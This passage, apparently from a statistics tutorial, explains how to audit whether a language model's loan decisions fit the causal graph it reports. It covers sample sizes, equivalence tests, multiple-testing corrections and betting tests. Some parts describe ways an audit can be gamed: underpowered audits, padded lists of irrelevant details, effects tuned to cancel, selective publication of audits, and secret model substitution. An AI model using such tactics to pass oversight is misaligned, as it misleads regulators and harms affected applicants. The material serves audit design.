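Suppose applicants' chances of approval are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A single answer then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between applicants and 1/6 from the model's own randomness. If postcode shifts everyone's chance by about the same amount, pairing removes the 1/12, and the auditor needs about 1,050 applicants instead of 1,560 per arm. If every applicant had a 50% chance, pairing would not reduce the number needed.

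Pairing saves the most queries when the model always gives the same answer to the same application. A single flip, a pair in which the decision changes with the postcode, then proves that postcode matters for that applicant. If postcode changed 5% of decisions, 32 pairs would have an 80% chance of including at least one flip. If 300 randomly chosen pairs produce no flips, the auditor can rule out a flip rate above 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs.

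Few auditors can count on such consistency. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that language models' outputs vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words. The auditor should therefore also submit some applications twice, unchanged. If the decision flips in 2% of those identical pairs, about six flips in 300 postcode pairs would be no evidence against the graph.

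Lowering the temperature to save queries is a bad idea anyway, unless the bank uses the lower setting too. Miller warns that doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. In the loan example, an applicant whose chance of approval fell from 90% to 80% with a southern postcode would probably be approved both times at temperature 0, so the effect would disappear from the audit. An applicant whose chance fell from 52% to 48% would go from certain approval to certain rejection.

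A better way to remove the noise is to use the probability of each possible next word, which some services report. If the decision is the first word of the answer, one query per version shows the applicant's chance of approval. Suppose postcode lowers approval by five points on average, but the effect varies between applicants with a standard deviation of ten points. The auditor would need roughly 32 applicants when using these probabilities, compared with about 1,080 when using one ordinary answer per version. The method doesn't work if the model reasons before it decides, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

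### Finding no effect does not confirm the graph

With 200 unpaired queries per arm, an auditor would miss a true five-point shift about 83% of the time. Even if both observed approval rates were exactly 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −10 to +10 points. A bank that wanted its model to pass could therefore pay for a small audit.

In an equivalence test, the auditor first states a margin, such as five percentage points, and the null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. To reject it at the 5% level and conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of that range.

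If the true effect is zero, the number of queries per arm for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²,

which is about 1,710 for a five-point margin and an approval rate of 50%. A small true effect makes the test much more expensive, because the estimate is then closer to one end of the permitted range.

| Margin | Queries per arm if the true effect is zero | Queries per arm if the true effect is half the margin |
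|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 1,710 | 4,950 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 30,900 |
| 1 point | 42,800 | 123,700 |

The missing arrow means that the effect is exactly zero, which no finite number of queries can show. The auditor can only show that the graph is approximately right, to within the margin.

The bank and the model's developer both benefit from a wide margin, so neither should set it alone. A regulator could start from the number of people affected. If the bank receives 100,000 applications a year and half come from the South, a five-point effect means 2,500 fewer loans for southerners every year. The 3.7-point effect of religion that Arcuschin and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4 would fall within a five-point margin, so the model would probably have passed a large enough equivalence test. A two-point margin seems easier to defend for postcode, though it takes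 about six times as many queries.

The margin also has a practical lower limit. If rewording alone moves the approval rate by four points, as in the earlier example, an auditor who uses rewritten letters can't expect to meet a one-point margin without a placebo edit. Whoever sets the margin should do so before seeing the results.

### A thousand answers about ten applicants

Writing applications takes work, so an auditor might write only ten and query the model 100 times about each. The resulting 1,000 answers aren't independent cases. Two answers about the same strong applicant will usually both be approvals, so the second adds little information about applicants in general.

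The design effect measures this loss. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per applicant and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same applicant. In the earlier example with chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, ρ is 1/3, because differences between applicants account for a third of the variance. With m = 100, the design effect is 1 + 99/3 = 34, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 29 independent ones. An auditor who treated all 1,000 as independent would report a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the overall approval rate instead of about 9.

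A paired comparison is less affected, because only differences between applicants in the effect of postcode matter. If that effect has a standard deviation of ten points, the correlation between paired differences for the same applicant is about 0.03 and the design effect is 3.9. The auditor's 100 pairs of answers for each of ten applicants then give about as much information as 260 pairs from different applicants. For a fixed number of queries, testing new applicants is never worse than repeating queries for the same ones, although repeats show which applicants are close to the line between approval and rejection.

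This mistake can change a conclusion. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each reading passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. In a pilot for the code-review study, three language models reviewed the same pieces of code. Pooling their results gave an apparently significant effect of code quality (p = 0.044), but grouping them by piece of code raised the p-value to 0.19, and grouping them by project raised it to 0.25.

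*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) explains that standard errors corrected for clustering still tend to be too small when there are few clusters, so ten applicants may be too few even for a careful analysis. With only one cluster, the data contain no information about variation between clusters. An auditor who uses a single template for every application therefore cannot tell from the results how much the effect of postcode would vary with the wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that tests of explanations rarely measure this sensitivity separately.

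Whether repeated answers count as independent also depends on what the test is meant to show. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. The same distinction applies here. A missing arrow means that postcode makes no difference for anybody, so 1,000 answers about ten applicants, or even about one, can refute it, but they can't show that the effect is small across all the bank's customers.

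All these calculations assume that the answer is yes or no. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that can be used when the model writes a letter to the applicant instead. The method samples many letters for each version of the prompt, measures how similar they are in meaning, and tests whether the edit changed them more than ordinary variation would. If the result is significant, the auditor still has to find out whether the letters differed in anything important.

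### Effects that averages hide

Postcode can have a large effect on individual decisions and none on the average approval rate, as with the earlier model that favoured northerners with low debt ratios and southerners with high ones. An auditor who compared only the two overall rates would miss this effect, however many queries they ran.

An effect may also be confined to borderline cases. Suppose nine applicants in ten are so strong or so weak that postcode makes no difference, but for the rest, a southern postcode lowers the chances from 65% to 35%. The average effect is three points. Detecting it with unpaired random applications takes about 4,400 queries per arm, while testing only borderline applicants takes about 40. The model could also pass an equivalence test on the average effect with a five-point margin, so the margin should apply to borderline applicants too.

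The auditor can find borderline applicants by querying each application several times and keeping those with mixed answers. The auditor then needs fresh queries for the test. If they selected applicants whose answers happened to differ between North and South, and then counted those same answers as evidence, random variation would look like an effect.

Social scientists face this problem in conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between profiles with randomly assigned attributes. Hainmueller and Hopkins had 1,396 Americans each make five choices between two imaginary immigrants, and found little evidence in the average effects of a penalty specific to Mexicans. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) reanalysed the data in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*. A test of the average difference between Mexican and European immigrants gave a p-value of 0.27.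 A test that also allowed the difference to vary with other attributes, such as education, gave 0.042. Adding a measure of how strongly respondents favoured their own ethnic group lowered the p-value to 0.019, even though fewer respondents had answered those questions.

In simulations with 3,000 respondents, Ham and colleagues' test, which is designed to detect variation in the effect, had only about three percentage points less power than the test of averages when the effect was the same for everyone. When this variation made up about 30% of the total variance, their test had about 20 points more power.

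### Why conditional independence is hard to test in records

A bank's records pose a further problem. Few applicants have exactly the same income, so to test Postcode ⊥ Decision | Income, an analyst has to compare people with similar incomes. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no method of doing this works in general. Suppose a test of X ⊥ Y | Z, with continuous Z, raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds. Then it also detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

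The idea of the proof is to hide one variable inside another:

1. Start with records in which the decision depends on postcode among people with the same income.
2. Change every income by a tiny fraction of a penny, so that a digit far beyond the decimal point encodes the postcode.
3. In the altered records, income reveals the postcode. Once we know the income, the postcode adds no information, so the independence holds exactly.
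4. The two sets of records are almost identical, so the test raises the alarm about equally often on both. On the altered records the alarm is false, which limits it to 5%. The limit therefore applies to the original records too.

A test might happen to react to those tiny changes, so the full proof covers many ways of hiding the postcode and shows that at least one works. It also applies to yes-or-no decisions, because only Z has to be continuous.

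Real incomes don't contain hidden postcodes, and *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem doesn't explain why these tests so often fail. The paper traces false alarms to the more ordinary problem in the earlier flu example. When a test compares residuals, errors in the two regressions can look like a relation between X and Y.

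In one of their experiments, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% raised false alarms 21% of the time, or 10% when the relevant parts of Z did not overlap. Adding test cases without improving the regressions can make this worse, because the test will eventually detect the regressions' errors and reject a true independence almost every time. He and colleagues also found that tuning a test to detect more violations can increase its false alarms, because the tuning may pick up these errors instead of a real dependence.

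Every workable test therefore assumes something about the data. Shah and Peters' method works if the two regressions improve quickly enough as the sample grows. Other methods assume that people with similar incomes behave similarly. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) shows that, under one version of this assumption, the smallest detectable violation shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5) when X and Y are categories. Halving the smallest detectable violation then takes nearly six times as much data, compared with four times for halving the smallest detectable difference in a simple comparison of approval rates.

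A simple test of this type groups applicants by income and shuffles the postcodes within each group. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) proves limits on the test's false alarm rate and shows that it loses little power when each group is just two applicants with neighbouring incomes.

In lending, a more natural assumption may be that a better credit score never hurts an applicant. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of assumption allows a test with a guaranteed false alarm rate at any sample size. An analyst could pair each southerner with a northerner who has an equal or lower score. If postcode is irrelevant, the southerners should do at least as well, so a consistent advantage for the northerners would be evidence against the graph. The guarantee fails if the model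 sometimes penalises a higher score.

### Randomising the postcode

An auditor who writes the applications can avoid most of this difficulty. The theorem applies only when Z is continuous, but the auditor can use a few fixed values, such as debt ratios of 20% and 60% and two standard credit histories. Many applications then share the same values, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate how the decision depends on them. The auditor can also assign postcodes by coin toss, so that the distribution of X given Z is known. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable in that case.

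Ham and colleagues use this knowledge in a conditional randomisation test. For the loan model it would work as follows:

1. Write the applications without postcodes, and toss a coin for each to choose North or South.
2. Submit them and record the decisions.
3. Calculate a statistic that should be large if postcode matters, such as the gap between the two approval rates.
4. Leave the decisions and all the other details as they are, toss the coins again, and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this 1,999 times.
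5. Add one to the number of repetitions in which the statistic was at least as large as the original, and divide by 2,000. The result is the p-value.

If 30 of the 1,999 repetitions match or exceed the original, the p-value is 31/2,000, or about 0.016. If postcode has no effect, the real tosses are no more closely related to the decisions than the repeated ones, so the original statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the 2,000. At a threshold of 0.05, the false alarm rate is therefore at most 5% for any sample size and any statistic. Repeating the tosses needs no further queries.

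The choice of statistic affects only the test's power. The gap between the overall approval rates would miss effects that cancel out on average, but the sum of the squared gaps within each combination of debt ratio and credit history could detect them. Ham and colleagues use a machine-learning model to look for such patterns among many attributes, and the p-value remains valid even if that model is badly wrong.

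The repeated tosses must follow the original procedure. If the auditor avoided implausible combinations, such as an expensive postcode with a very low income, the repetitions must avoid them too. If one toss determined the postcode for all 100 queries about an applicant, each repetition must also toss once per applicant. This accounts for the clustering without estimating the correlation between answers. With ten applicants, there are then only 1,024 possible assignments, however many answers the auditor collects.

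For paired applications, the auditor can instead randomly swap the two decisions within each pair. Only pairs that flip affect the p-value. If 20 pairs flip and the southern version is rejected in 16 of them, the p-value is about 0.012.

Randomisation can't fix a faulty edit, such as one that also changes the letter's tone, or guarantee that the auditor will find a violation. A model that used postcode only when the debt ratio was between 35% and 40% would pass every test at 20% and 60%, so the auditor should vary the values across applications, even if each test compares only applications with the same values.

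## How should the results of many tests be combined?

An audit usually involves many tests, and some will fail by chance even if the model follows its graph exactly. If an auditor runs 51 tests of true implications, each with a 5% false alarm rate, they should expect 51 × 0.05 = 2.55 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵¹, or about 93%. In the NHANES study, 46 of 51 tests failed, so chance explains very little of that result, but an audit with three or four failures would be harder to judge.

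### Four corrections, one list

Suppose the loan model reports that five details have no direct effect on its decisions. The auditor changes each detail in a separate experiment and gets the p-values in the table. Four of them are below 0.05. The other columns show the threshold each p-value must meet under four common corrections.

| Detail changed | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
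|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later repayment | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Postcode | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Income | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Branch | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Religion | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| Violations found | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for each test. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, at or below 5%. With five tests, for example, each has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is at most 5%.

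Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer violations. It starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/5, then compares the next with 0.05/4, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, which here is the one for income.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.05/5. The auditor finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as violations. Income's p-value of 0.032 is above its own limit of 0.030, but income still counts as a violation because branch has a larger p-value that meets its limit. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method divides these limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28.

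The choice of which error rate to control depends on what happens after an alarm. If a bank will stop using the model over a single violation, the tests should control the family-wise error rate. If an engineer will investigate every alarm, it is acceptable for about one alarm in 20 to be false, and the tests will miss fewer real violations than under family-wise control.

People can manipulate a false discovery rate by choosing which tests to include. Suppose an auditor adds 15 edits that are certain to reveal violations, bringing the total to 20 tests. The next p-value then has a limit of 16 × 0.05/20 = 0.04, barely stricter than the uncorrected 0.05. The expected share of false alarms among the published violations would still be low, but the violation that people cared about could easily be a false alarm.

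### When the tests share data

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli keep their guarantees regardless of how the tests depend on each other. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and tests with a particular kind of positive dependence, which two-sided tests on shared data may not have.

An auditor can easily make the tests dependent by accident. To save queries, they might compare all five edited versions of the applications with the same set of original answers, which takes six sets of answers instead of ten. If the original answers happen to include unusually few approvals, all five edits will seem to raise the approval rate. Collecting a separate set of original answers for each edit would make the five tests independent.

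Tests on records nearly always share data. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing*, show that the errors of such tests can be positively or negatively related. In one example, A affects B and C, and B also affects C. The correlation is 0.15 between A and C, and −0.15 between B and C. If a sample exaggerates the direct effect of A on C, the first correlation moves away from zero and the second moves towards it, so one test becomes more likely to find a dependence and the other less likely. If the effect of B on C had the opposite sign, both correlations would move away from zero. The graph is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from the graph alone how the errors are related.

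The Bonferroni correction is valid whether or not errors are independent, although Mazaheri and colleagues describe it as treating them as independent. They are right, however, that it is too strict when several tests largely repeat one another.

### What a correction costs

With 20 tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0025, so a gap must exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting a shift in approvals from 50% to 55% with 80% power then takes about 2,970 queries per arm, compared with about 1,560 for a single test. The total for all 20 tests rises from about 62,000 queries to about 119,000. If the auditor stays at 1,560 queries per arm, the power of each test falls from 80% to about 41%.

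Corrections therefore make the audit less likely to report false violations but more likely to miss real ones. The developer benefits from fewer false reports, while the missed violations harm southern applicants.

A model could also make its audit easier to pass by listing more irrelevant details. If it named 100, the Bonferroni limit for each test would be 0.0005, and a test with 1,560 queries per arm would detect a five-point effect of postcode only about a quarter of the time. The auditor can prevent this by deciding in advance which commitments matter most and giving those higher limits. Bonferroni's guarantee requires only that the limits add up to 0.05, so postcode could have a limit of 0.03 while the other 99 details share 0.02.

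Running fewer tests also helps, and Jeong and colleagues give this as a reason to use short lists of independencies. Testing all 17 independencies that the loan graph implies would give a limit of about 0.003, while testing a basis set of three gives a limit of about 0.017.

### Is any commitment broken, or do they all hold?

The corrected list shows which commitments the model appears to break. A regulator who only needs to know whether the model breaks any commitment can use a global test, whose null hypothesis is that every commitment holds.

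The simplest global test flags a violation if the smallest p-value meets the Bonferroni limit. It works well when one violation is large, but it can miss many small ones. If ten tests all gave p-values of 0.15, none would come near the limit of 0.005, although ten such low values would be very unlikely if every commitment held. Fisher's method, explained below, combines ten independent p-values of 0.15 into a single p-value of 0.009. But if one p-value were 0.003 and the other nine were 0.5, the Bonferroni test would flag a violation, while Fisher's method would give 0.24.

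A bank may want to make the stronger claim that the model keeps all its commitments to within a stated margin. Every commitment then has to pass an equivalence test, but no correction for multiple testing is needed. If at least one effect is really as large as the margin, the bank reaches the wrong conclusion only if the test of that effect wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

A good model may fail if it has to pass every test. Suppose a model completely ignores 20 details, and each equivalence test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, the model will pass all of them with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. To raise this to 80%, each test needs a power of 0.8^(1/20), or about 98.9%. With a five-point margin and an approval rate near 50%, that takes about 3,500 queries per arm, roughly twice as many as for 80% power on a single test.

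An audit is inconclusive if the global test finds no violation but some of the equivalence tests fail. The auditor then has too little data to say whether the model's behaviour fits the graph it reported.

### Fisher's C

The ecologist Bill Shipley turned Fisher's method into a test of a whole causal graph. The analyst tests each of the k independencies in a basis set and combines the p-values into

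C = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

If an independence holds, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −2 ln p follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of k independent terms of this kind, C, therefore follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For the five loan p-values in the table, C is 37.3 with ten degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of about 0.00005. This is very strong evidence that the model breaks at least one commitment, even though only one or two individual violations remain significant under the strictest corrections.

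Lefcheck (2015), in *piecewiseSEM*, applied the test to surveys of Californian kelp forests at 35 sites over eight years. The graph linked storms, kelp cover, the number of species and the complexity of the food web. With five independencies, C was 15.64 and the p-value was 0.11, so the graph passed. It had also passed in the original analysis, which treated all the surveys as independent. But once Lefcheck allowed for differences between sites, the arrow from spring kelp cover to the number of species was no longer significant. The global test could not have revealed this, because tests of independence don't detect unnecessary arrows.

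The chi-square distribution is right only under several assumptions:

- The p-values are independent. According to Shipley and Douma (2021), in *Testing piecewise structural equations models in the presence of latent variables*, this holds for the basis set with one statement per missing arrow, conditional on the parents of both variables. It would not hold for a list of all 17 independencies in the loan graph.
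- Each test is valid. The version in Shipley's *shipley.test2*, a function in R, assumes normally distributed variables and straight-line relations, though users can replace the values with ranks.
- The data include every variable that the tests need. Shipley and Douma extend the method to graphs with hidden variables by testing only the independencies among the observed ones. In one of their examples, hiding a single variable reduces the list from six independencies to three.

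Dependence between the tests can produce a false alarm. In an extreme case, if an auditor entered the same p-value of 0.15 five times, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of 0.04. A single invalid test, such as a badly chosen regression, can also lead the auditor to reject a correct graph, because with five independencies one p-value of 0.0001 is enough for rejection whatever the other four are.

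An auditor who queries a model can meet these conditions more easily than an ecologist can. Using separate queries for each commitment makes the p-values independent, and randomising the edits makes each test valid. Even then, a significant C shows only that at least one commitment fails. To find out which, the auditor still needs the individual p-values, corrected for multiple testing.

### Is the graph better than a shuffled one?

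Corrections for multiple testing assume that each p-value is valid, but p-values from tests on records often aren't. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) simulated data from known graphs with nonlinear relations. In some settings, up to 20% of the tests rejected true independencies, even after a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

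They therefore compare a graph with shuffled versions of itself:

1. For each variable, test whether it is independent of each of its non-descendants, given its parents, and count the violations.
2. Shuffle the variables' names, so that Postcode might take the place of Decision, and count the violations of the new graph on the same data.
3. Repeat this many times, and calculate the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the original.

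This share is a p-value for the null hypothesis that the graph is no better than a random labelling. A low value therefore favours the graph, unlike in the tests described so far. If the share is above 5%, Eulig and colleagues call the graph falsified. A shuffled graph implies as many independencies as the original, with the same numbers of variables held fixed, so flaws in the tests should affect both graphs about equally.

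They also calculate the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. If this is above 5%, the test can't distinguish the graph from a random one. For example, the chain Smoking → Tar → Lung cancer has six labellings, and reversing the chain gives an equivalent graph, so the share is two in six. The loan graph has 120 labellings, and only two are equivalent to the original, including the original itself and the one that swaps debt ratio and credit history. It can therefore pass, but its p-value can't be lower than 2/120, or about 0.017.

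Eulig and colleagues tried the test on three real datasets. They used graphs that experts generally accept for two of them, and for the third, which covers cloud services, a graph derived from which service calls which.

| Data | Implied independencies that failed | Share of shuffled graphs that did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling proteins in human cells | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 50% | 0.0% |
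| Delays in a cloud computing system | 22% | 0.0% |

All three graphs passed, including one with half its implications contradicted. Other graphs came from simulated experts who made mistakes. On artificial data, these graphs failed on average when the expert knew the arrows among no more than 60% of the variables, or when there were at least 1.5 times as many errors as true arrows. The test was stricter on the real data, where graphs failed with half as many errors as true arrows.

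Eulig and colleagues argue that many graphs fail to beat a random one, though they acknowledge that this test may seem "a low bar". Three algorithms each inferred a graph from half the protein data, and two of the graphs were not significantly better than shuffled ones on the other half.

Jeong and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the same proteins. They tested ten implied independencies, found that three failed at the 5% level, and suggested that the experts' graph may need revision. If the ten tests were valid and independent, three or more failures would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the graph is probably wrong somewhere. The two groups used slightly different graphs and different tests, but their conclusions are compatible regardless, because a graph with some errors can still be much better than a random one.

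An auditor of a language model usually needs to know whether the reported graph is right, so the permutation test is too lenient. Suppose an application has 20 details, and the model reports that only debt ratio and credit history affect its decision, but it also uses postcode. The reported pair omits one of the three details the model uses, and only three of the 190 possible pairs omit so few. A version of the test that shuffled the 20 details would therefore give a p-value of 3/190, or 0.016. The graph would pass even though it omits postcode, the influence that a regulator most wants to find.

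### Tests that nobody counted

A correction for 20 tests is of little use if the auditor ran 200. An auditor might ask the model for its graph three times, try four wordings of the prompt, include five models, and use both template edits and rewritten letters. That makes 120 combinations for a single commitment, and about six would give p-values below 0.05 even if every model kept the commitment. If the auditor published only the most striking combination, readers could not tell how many others had been tried.

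Selection can also favour the model. Suppose a model breaks a commitment, and an audit has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the bank commissions five independent audits and publishes the most favourable result, the chance that the published audit finds nothing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The bank could similarly ask for several graphs and submit the one that best fits the answers used to test it.

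The simplest remedy is to settle the plan before making any decision queries. The plan should specify the exact version of the model, the edits and wordings, the number of queries and the correction for multiple tests. It also needs a rule for choosing between graphs if the model reports several, such as testing the first one or only the arrows that appear in most of them. Anything beyond the plan counts as exploratory, as in a preregistered study.

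Held-out cases let the auditor explore first and test later. For example, they could try 200 edits on one set of applications, pick the five most suspicious, and test only those on new applications with new queries. The auditor then corrects for five tests instead of 200, which reduces the queries needed to detect a five-point shift from about 4,040 per arm to about 2,320. An auditor can collect this second dataset in an afternoon.

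### Stopping when a violation appears

An auditor might also check the results as they arrive and stop once the p-value falls below 0.05. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the overall false alarm rate is about 19%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%.

Anytime-valid tests let the auditor check the results after every query and stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such a test as a bet against the null hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

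In the earlier example of paired applications, 20 pairs flipped, and the southern version was rejected in 16 of them. If postcode doesn't matter, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The auditor splits an imaginary £1 into two 50p funds, one for betting that the southern version is rejected and one for betting that the other version is. At every flip, the auditor bets half of the money in each fund at even odds, so a fund grows by 50% if its bet wins and shrinks by 50% if it loses. After the 20 flips, the fund for southern rejections has 0.5 × 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about £20.50, and the other has almost nothing.

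In a fair game, the chance that £1 ever grows to £20 is at most one in 20, so the auditor can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the money reaches £20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines an e-process as a running total E whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule the auditor uses to decide when to stop. So, under the null hypothesis, P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α at the moment of stopping. The guarantee also holds if the auditor uses earlier answers to choose the next prompt.

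This flexibility makes the betting test less sensitive. An ordinary test of the same 20 flips gave a p-value of 0.012, well below 0.05, while the betting test only just reached its limit. But if the violation is large, the betting test can stop early and save queries.

Researchers have used such tests to check whether a provider secretly answers some queries with a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated 2,000 audits of up to 200 queries each, in which a substitute answered 30% of the queries. The betting test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to detect an unrelated model. It detected each more than 99% of the time and raised false alarms in 0.45% of honest cases. When the substitute was the same model at a different temperature, the test was almost always still inconclusive after 200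 queries.

The speed of detection depends on how well the auditor bets. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), a strategy fixed in advance from a guess about the substitute took 23 to 50 queries, while strategies that learned during the audit took 36 to 218. Splitting the money between the two approaches took at most 16 more queries than the faster one, and it still detected the substitute after 95 queries when the guess was wrong. Neither study tested a causal graph, but a graph audit could start with such a check, because the audit's results would mean little if the provider changed the model halfway through.

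Testing conditional independence in records remains difficult with anytime-valid tests. Waudby-Smith, Kennedy and Ramdas (2023), in *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference*, prove a version of Shah and Peters' impossibility result for tests that allow continuous checking. They also adapt Shah and Peters' test to continuous checking, under a similar condition on its regressions.

An auditor who uses betting tests must still account for how many were run. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of true commitments could have up to a 64% chance that at least one reaches £20, and could then publish only that one. A global test instead requires the average amount of money across all 20 to reach £20. This average is a valid e-process even if the tests share data, so unlike Fisher's C, it doesn't require independence. If only one commitment is broken, its test would have to turn £1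 into about £400 to bring the average to £20 on its own, which is the betting equivalent of a Bonferroni correction.

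## What does a passed or failed audit show about the model?

Suppose the loan model passes its audit. Its reported graph has arrows into Decision only from debt ratio and credit history, and equivalence tests show that every other detail on the form has an effect of less than two percentage points. The bank can then tell a regulator that the model's decisions fit its graph on applications like those in the audit. It is harder to tell whether the graph is correct and whether the model has any insight into its own decisions.

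### What a pass leaves open

Many other graphs would have passed the same tests, including Markov-equivalent ones, graphs with unnecessary arrows, and graphs in which debt ratio and credit history act through a hidden concept.

Effects can also cancel. Suppose the model writes down a risk rating from 0 to 10 before it decides, and reports that postcode affects neither the rating nor the decision. In fact, a southern postcode raises the rating by two points, and each extra point lowers the chance of approval by five percentage points. But at any given rating, the model is ten percentage points more likely to approve a southerner. The total effect of a southern postcode is

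direct effect + effect through the rating = 10 + 2 × (−5) = 0.

An auditor who changes the postcode and looks only at decisions will find no effect on any applicant, so dividing the applicants into groups won't help. Reading the ratings would reveal the problem. If the bank started to make decisions from the ratings with a fixed rule, southerners could lose ten points.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the general case. If one variable has a direct effect of 1 on another and an indirect effect of α × β, the two effects cancel when αβ = −1. The no-cancellation assumption rules out such cases as unlikely coincidences. This is reasonable when nobody has tuned the effects to each other, but a developer might have trained the loan model to approve equal shares of northerners and southerners. Such training pushes the total effect towards zero without necessarily removing either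 path. The model can also pass when the effects only approximately cancel. With a direct effect of nine points, the total effect would be one point, which is within a two-point margin.

An auditor needs the no-cancellation assumption to conclude from a pass that an arrow is absent. A violation refutes the graph without it.

A pass may also not hold for other inputs. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias reduced disparities in simplified hiring tests but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) conclude that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests". They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, using names to signal race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant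 difference after correction for multiple testing.

To find out what disparities their analysis could have missed, the researchers planted artificial ones in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. For hiring, additional data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the largest that *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found for charitable aid. For lending and triage, the data could not rule out a penalty that large, so a bank could not justifiably cite the study as proof that these models lend fairly.

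### A graph that commits to almost nothing

A model can make its audit easier to pass by reporting more arrows. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, saw this pattern in language models' claims about the world. They asked the models about seven social and economic variables, one pair at a time, to find out which the models said affect which. They then estimated how many statements would have to change for the whole list to fit a single graph. Only one list needed no changes, and it connected every pair. Several other lists with good scores were also extremely dense. Jahn and Janzing therefore give separate results for graphs with at most two thirds of the possible connections, and warn against judging causal statements on compatibility alone.

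The violation rate in an audit of decisions has the same weakness, so the auditor should publish the number and strength of the commitments alongside it. The auditor can measure strength by testing the same commitments on other models. A commitment to ignore the application's reference number is weak if every lending model ignores it, while a commitment to ignore income is strong if most models use it. The table uses invented data to compare three models that read the same form, which has ten details.

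| Model | Details reported as irrelevant | Average share of other models that use them | Violations expected from a typical model | Violations found | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40% | 3.2 | 2 | 25% |
| B | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 2 | 25% |
| C | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Model C has the lowest violation rate, but its only commitment is to ignore the reference number. Models A and B have equal rates, yet A broke fewer commitments than a typical model would have with the same report, and B broke more. With so few commitments, the differences could easily be due to chance. The auditor should also list each commitment with its estimated effect and margin, because a violation that involves using religion is worse than one that involves using the order of the lines on the form.

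### True of the world or true of the model

The statement "postcode makes no difference once debt ratio and credit history are known" could be about whether people repay their loans or about how the model decides. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

| | The model ignores postcode | The model uses postcode |
|---|---|---|
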